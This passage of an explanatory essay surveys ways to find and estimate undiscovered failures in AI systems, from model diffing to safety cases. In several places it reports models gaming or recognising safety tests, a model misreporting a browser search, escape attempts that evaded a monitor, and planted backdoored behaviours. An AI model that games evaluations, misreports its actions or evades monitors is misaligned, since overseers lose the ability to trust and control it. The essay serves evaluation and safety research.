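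The party feature, which Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents as an "unknown unknown", is a poor example because Jiralerspong and Bricken had expected it from earlier research. The copyright feature is better evidence because they hadn't known about that difference between the models. Yet refusing to reproduce copyrighted text is hardly a failure, and the absurd refusal appeared only when they turned the feature up. The researchers found an unexpected mechanism but didn't predict a failure that later occurred in ordinary use.

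Most of the features assigned to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The paper's main text gives no false-alarm rate, but Anthropic describes thousands of candidates, of which only a small fraction may matter. Results also varied across the five training runs. The party feature appeared in all five, a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama in four, and some narrower political features in only two or three. The researchers also reintroduced their own expectations by selecting descriptions that sounded concerning, so they would have missed a harmful feature with a dull description.

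When researchers compare two versions of the same model, they can follow its features through each stage of training. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that this method isolated features linked to two behaviours that other researchers had planted, one of which was writing insecure code. Finding a planted behaviour shows that the method can work, but the researchers already knew the behaviour was there.

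### Comparing two versions from their answers

Most users of commercial models have no access to activations. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared model versions using only their answers in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). They sent both versions 1,000 prompts from real users. An LLM described how each pair of answers differed, a program clustered the descriptions, and an LLM summarised each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". A judge model tested the hypotheses on 500 other prompts.

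The method found undocumented changes between two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. By counting, the researchers confirmed that the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. These layout changes are minor, but the method found them without anyone specifying them in advance.

Tests on altered models gave mixed results. The method detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice. The judge attributed this behaviour to the correct model every time it appeared, but it appeared on only 3.4% of the prompts, about 17. Another model had been trained to assume its user was a woman. Neither this method nor one that read the answers through another model's internal features detected that assumption. Kempf and colleagues later found that the model had never put it into words in its answers to these prompts. Reading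 the altered model's own activations might have revealed it.

Comparing software versions works well for finding faults introduced by an update, as Waymo's school-bus fault was in August 2025. If engineers had replayed the same recorded drives through the old and new software, the comparison would have shown the new version pulling away from a stopped school bus earlier, even if nobody had listed school buses as a risk. But the recordings would have had to include such a stop, and the comparison would have missed any fault present in both versions.

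### Cost, access and what each search finds

| Search | What testers need | Main cost | Failures it can find | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metamorphic testing | Unlabelled inputs and a relation | Several queries per test; checking false alarms | Answers that change when they shouldn't, or stay the same when they should change | The same error on both inputs |
| Error groups | Labelled examples and embeddings | Labels; confirming each group | Weaknesses on a recognisable kind of input | Rare failures and inputs absent from the data |
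| Invented tests and audits | Access to the system, a generator and a judge | About $0.10 per question in two studies; far more work per agent task | Failures on new tasks and in long interactions | Whatever the generator doesn't try or the judge doesn't recognise |
| Comparing internals | The weights of both models | Training a feature dictionary; sorting thousands of candidates | Mechanisms that could affect behaviour | Weaknesses both models share |
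| Comparing answers | Both versions and a set of prompts | Queries and an LLM judge | Changes between releases | Differences that never show in an answer |

The search that takes the least effort per test does not always take the least effort per confirmed fault. Cho and colleagues found that 62% of violations were real faults, and at that rate a tester has to read about 16 violations to confirm ten. Jiralerspong and Bricken deliberately accepted more false alarms, because in a safety audit missing a feature matters more than making an unnecessary check. That is sensible only if someone has time to check the extra alarms.

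A hospital that buys its booking agent from a supplier probably can't inspect the model's internals, but it could begin with metamorphic tests. For example, it could check that two patients with the same medical needs get equally urgent appointments whatever order they give their details in. If the hospital keeps records of correct bookings, it can also look for groups of patients the agent often fails. An AI-driven search takes more work to set up, but could try combinations of events that staff wouldn't think of, such as a patient cancelling while the agent is moving the appointment.

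Testers can use what a laborious search finds to design a simpler one. GPT-4o's failure to replace the dog suggests checking whether three edits requested together give the same sentence as the same edits requested one at a time. A developer could run that check on thousands of sentences after every update, without an answer key.

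## Estimating what has not been found and what a pass can certify

A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know both what a search for failures has found and how much it has missed. The failures already collected give some evidence about what it missed. If many categories have only one example, the search has probably missed a good deal.

### The Good–Turing estimate

The statistician I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula in 1953. According to *Besting Good–Turing* (2025), it came out of his wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park. Suppose a hospital has sorted n failures of its booking agent into categories, and f₁ of those categories contain exactly one failure. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a category nobody has seen is

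f₁ / n.

If 12 of 200 collected failures are each the only one in their category, the chance that the next failure will belong to a new category is 6%. This estimate comes from treating each collected failure as if it had arrived after the other 199. Its category would be new only if none of the others shared it, which is true of 12 of the 200.

The 6% is a share of failures, not of bookings or categories. If the agent fails on 2% of bookings, about 0.12% of bookings, or one in 830, fail in a way missing from the catalogue. There may be many missing categories, each of them rare. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates a lower bound on their number as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of categories seen exactly once and exactly twice. If f₂ is 8, the lower bound is about nine missing categories.

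Twelve is a small count, and chance alone could easily move the estimate between about 3% and 10%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a bound on the error that holds for any mixture of common and rare categories. With 200 failures, the bound is 36 percentage points at 95% confidence, and getting it below five points would take about 10,000 failures. The error should be much smaller than this bound for most collections, but the 6% is still a rough figure.

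The estimate also depends on how finely the coders divide the failures. If they split a category with two cases into two categories with one case each, the estimate rises from 6% to 7%. If they file all 12 rare cases under "other", it falls to zero, although the agent has not changed. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, sorted recordings from wearable motion sensors. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and left more of the recordings in categories with few examples. The hospital should settle its codebook before counting the failures, and publish it with the estimate.

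### When no new category turns up

The 23 further incidents that Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked all fitted their existing failure modes. If a share p of incidents belonged to new categories, the chance of seeing none in n incidents would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 23 incidents the limit is about 12%, so up to one incident in eight could still belong to a new category. For larger samples the limit is close to 3/n, and getting it below 1% takes 299 incidents in a row without a new category.

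Software testers can collect huge numbers of cases with a fuzzer, a program that feeds generated inputs to another program to make it fail. *STADS* (2018) treats each new path through the program being tested as a species, and uses the Good–Turing formula to estimate the chance that the next input will find another. After 100 hours of one run, a simpler estimate put that chance at about two in 100 million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if the fuzzer has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input will expose one.

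OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to a language model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues ran an automated audit of about 700,000 ChatGPT replies written by GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new type of misbehaviour. They concluded, at 95% confidence, that any new type occurred in fewer than 0.00286% of replies, or about one in 35,000.

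A type at exactly that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit never misses a type that appears at least ten times, and that at most ten new types exist. Under these assumptions, the chance of missing one or more new types is at most 5%.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption about the audit. The evidence for that assumption is that the same kind of audit, run on earlier data, would have caught "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1 before release. The model was using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited because it covers only one behaviour, and a fairly common one.

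Even under a limit this low, a service that sends 100 million replies a day could produce one new type of misbehaviour almost 2,900 times a day. The limit also doesn't cover business customers, programmers who connect to the model directly or conversations with attached files, because the sample left them out.

### Two teams searching separately

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and counting how many of the next catch carry marks. This method, capture–recapture, also works for failure modes. Suppose one team finds 30 failure modes in the booking agent and a second team, working separately, finds 24, 18 of which the first team also found.

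| | Second team found it | Second team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First team found it | 18 | 12 |
| First team missed it | 6 | 4 (estimated) |

The second team found 18 of the first team's 30 failure modes, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the failure modes, then the 24 it found come from a total of 40. Together the teams found 36, so about four remain. The formula for the total is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the two teams' counts and m is the overlap. With numbers this small, the standard error is about three, so the number remaining could be anywhere from zero to about ten.

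Someone also has to decide when two descriptions refer to the same failure mode. If a stricter reader accepted only 15 matches, the estimated total would rise to 48, with nine still to find.

### Updates, new users and like-minded testers

These calculations assume that the system stays the same, that the sample represents how it is used, and that finding one failure doesn't change the chance of finding another.

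An update breaks the first assumption. An estimate from Waymo's July 2025 incidents would not have covered the school-bus fault, which arrived with the August release. Repairs also change the share of failures that fall outside the catalogue. Suppose that share is 6% for an agent, and the developer then removes 90% of the failures inside the catalogue. The agent fails far less often, but about 39% of its remaining failures are now outside the catalogue. The old 6% would be badly wrong, but the figure of one booking in 830 would still hold if the repair had no side effects.

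Changes in use break the second assumption. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. Failures that nobody notices never enter the sample, so every estimate covers only the kinds of failure that someone can detect.

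The third assumption fails when reports copy one another. If one unusual failure makes the news and 15 people report the same thing, its category no longer counts as seen once, and the Good–Turing estimate drops even though the repeated reports add no information. Capture–recapture also gives too low an estimate when testers think alike. If the booking agent had 20 more failure modes that neither team would think of testing, the table above would look the same, but the number left to find would be 24 instead of four.

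Teams that use different methods, such as reading traces and running metamorphic tests, are less likely to share such gaps. If the methods tend to find different failures, the overlap shrinks and the estimate comes out too high, which is safer than too low. Using LLMs from two companies as the two teams is a weaker precaution, because Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same errors.

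### Models that recognise a test

A learner who normally speeds will keep to the limit during a driving test. The test is still useful because it checks whether the candidate can drive safely, and a candidate can't fake a skill they lack. Speed cameras, the police and insurers deal with people who can drive safely but don't.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognizing or suspecting that it is being tested, creates the same difficulty for AI systems. It is a bigger threat to tests of conduct than to tests of skill, though a model could also do badly on a skill test on purpose. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). This figure doesn't show how differently the model would have behaved in ordinary use, because a model can consider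 the possibility without acting on it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent cheats on 1% of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test and never cheats when it does. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 test runs, only about 40 runs can reveal the cheating, and there is a 67% chance that none will. A tester who saw no cheating in the 1,000 runs would calculate an upper limit of 0.3% on the cheating rate, less than a third of the true rate. If the agent suspected a test every time, no number of runs would reveal the cheating.

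Some models behave better when they think they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that suppressing evaluation awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task designed to tempt models to cheat and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, but if they hold, a single release changed how much a test of conduct can show.

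Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling the agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect. The results shifted in one direction when the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction when it was wrong.

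The two findings may be compatible, because the line added to Fable's task mentioned agents' behaviour and so revealed part of the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. Either way, a tester can't assume that the scores are too high, since a model that guesses the purpose wrongly may look worse than it is.

Tests built from real conversations are harder for a model to recognise as tests. Williams and colleagues propose taking conversations that users had with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user message and having the new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own conversations into tests and real use, it labelled about 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the conversations simulated this way and 5.4% of the real ones.

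Agents are harder to test in this way because an unreleased agent can't safely repeat its actions on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another LLM imitate the tools' responses. A model then compared pairs of traces, one real and one imitated, and tried to pick the real one. At first it chose the imitation 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the imitating LLM could also consult the original trace, the program code, past tool results and read-only services.

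The forecasts made from these simulations were useful but not always close. For GPT-5.4, the method predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. The gap appears to have arisen mainly because the simulation ran the model differently from the live service. The method can also miss rare failures, since one that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

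A failure during a test is stronger evidence than a pass. After AISI's security incident in July 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The paper advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that the situation isn't real. A model that wrongly takes a test for a simulation could make the same mistake about a real person.

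### What a pass can support

A pass supports a narrower claim than "this system is safe" or "this system is as good as a qualified person". A certificate for the hospital's booking agent might contain the following, though the figures are invented.

| Part | Example | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Release 4.2, with its instructions and tools | After any change to the model, instructions or tools |
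| Conditions | Adult outpatients, by text message, in English | When the hospital adds a clinic or a language |
| Copies | Up to 300 at once, including a failure of the booking system | When more copies run or they share a new service |
| Categories tested | 36 failure modes, with an error rate and upper limit for each | When a new failure mode appears |
| Remainder | About one booking in 830 fails in some other way | When use changes or new incidents alter the estimate |
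| Monitoring | Staff check 200 random bookings a week | When staff stop checking or the checks prove unreliable |

A driving licence can leave most of this out, because it covers one person whose habits change slowly.

The monitoring sample has to be large enough to catch the failures it is meant to catch. If a new fault affects 1% of bookings, a random sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one case. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is 18%, and staff would probably need several weeks to see one. They also have to recognise it as a failure. A random sample is best for estimating rates, while alarms for particular dangers, such as an urgent patient with no appointment, can cover every booking.

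OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) follows a similar division. It uses fixed tests to measure known risks, and adds simulated deployment, audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring during training and use.

Monitoring is getting harder. In AISI's tests, models tried to break out of a restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest of the simulated environments, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, 凤凰网 reports. The model's safeguards were switched off for the tests, and it still refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

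Reading a model's reasoning may also help less in future. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models managed only six-minute problems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A certificate that relies on monitoring therefore also needs a test of the monitor, such as planting known failures and counting how many it catches.

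### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Safety engineers usually start from the harm instead of the error. In Khlaaf's terms, a hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and its risk depends on how likely and severe the harm is. One hazard for the booking agent is that an urgent patient gets no timely appointment. The agent might cause this by inventing a confirmation, losing an instruction or failing in some way that nobody has listed. A separate program that reports every urgent referral without an appointment after 24 hours would catch all of these. Hazard analysis can therefore protect against failure modes missing from the catalogue, as long as someone has thought of the harm they lead to.

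Some engineering methods do not carry over to AI. One is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part of a machine can break and trace the effects. Khlaaf objects that this method suits hardware, whose parts break at random and at measurable rates. Software failures come from the design, so they recur under the same conditions until someone changes the design, and they can arise from the interaction of parts that each work as intended.

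Khlaaf instead recommends borrowing a concept from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. Without one, a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess its risks. This is the strongest reason for stating the conditions in a certificate.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) adapt failure analysis to systems in which people and AI work together. They map every point where one passes information to the other. At each point, they ask questions that nobody would normally ask about a human colleague: whether the same input always produces the same output, how much the output changes after a small change to the input, and whether performance declines gradually or suddenly at the edge of the intended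 conditions.

Larwood and colleagues give the example of an imaginary AI system that recommends the order in which aircraft should land. If the recommended order keeps changing, a busy controller may not understand it in time, and may then ignore the system or follow it blindly. Each response needs its own safeguard. Designers can ask these questions before they build anything. But Larwood and colleagues give no evidence of how many real failures the questions uncover, and they acknowledge that checking whether a design domain is right remains an open problem.

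A safety case uses such evidence to support each step of a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. An exam result could be part of that evidence, but the developer would have to explain why it predicts safe behaviour in the hospital. A pass alone does not include that explanation, which critics can challenge once it is written down.

The argument is only as good as the effort to find its flaws. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, the official review found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was already safe. A developer could make the same mistake by collecting only tests the system passes. Independent reviewers should be able to add their own tests.

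### What standards and laws require

UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case and feedback from actual use, but sets no pass mark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act ties a vehicle's authorisation to the places and circumstances in which it will drive itself, and provides for monitoring once it is on the road. Both are more like the certificate described above than a driving licence.

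General AI laws cover some of the same parts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, state the system's intended purpose and accuracy, and monitor it after sale. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model and to notify the state of critical safety incidents.

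Neither law explicitly requires an estimate of the failures that nobody has found. A developer can identify every known and foreseeable risk and still not know what share of failures lies outside the list. Regulators could ask for such an estimate with little extra work, because a well-kept incident register already contains the two numbers used in the Good–Turing formula.
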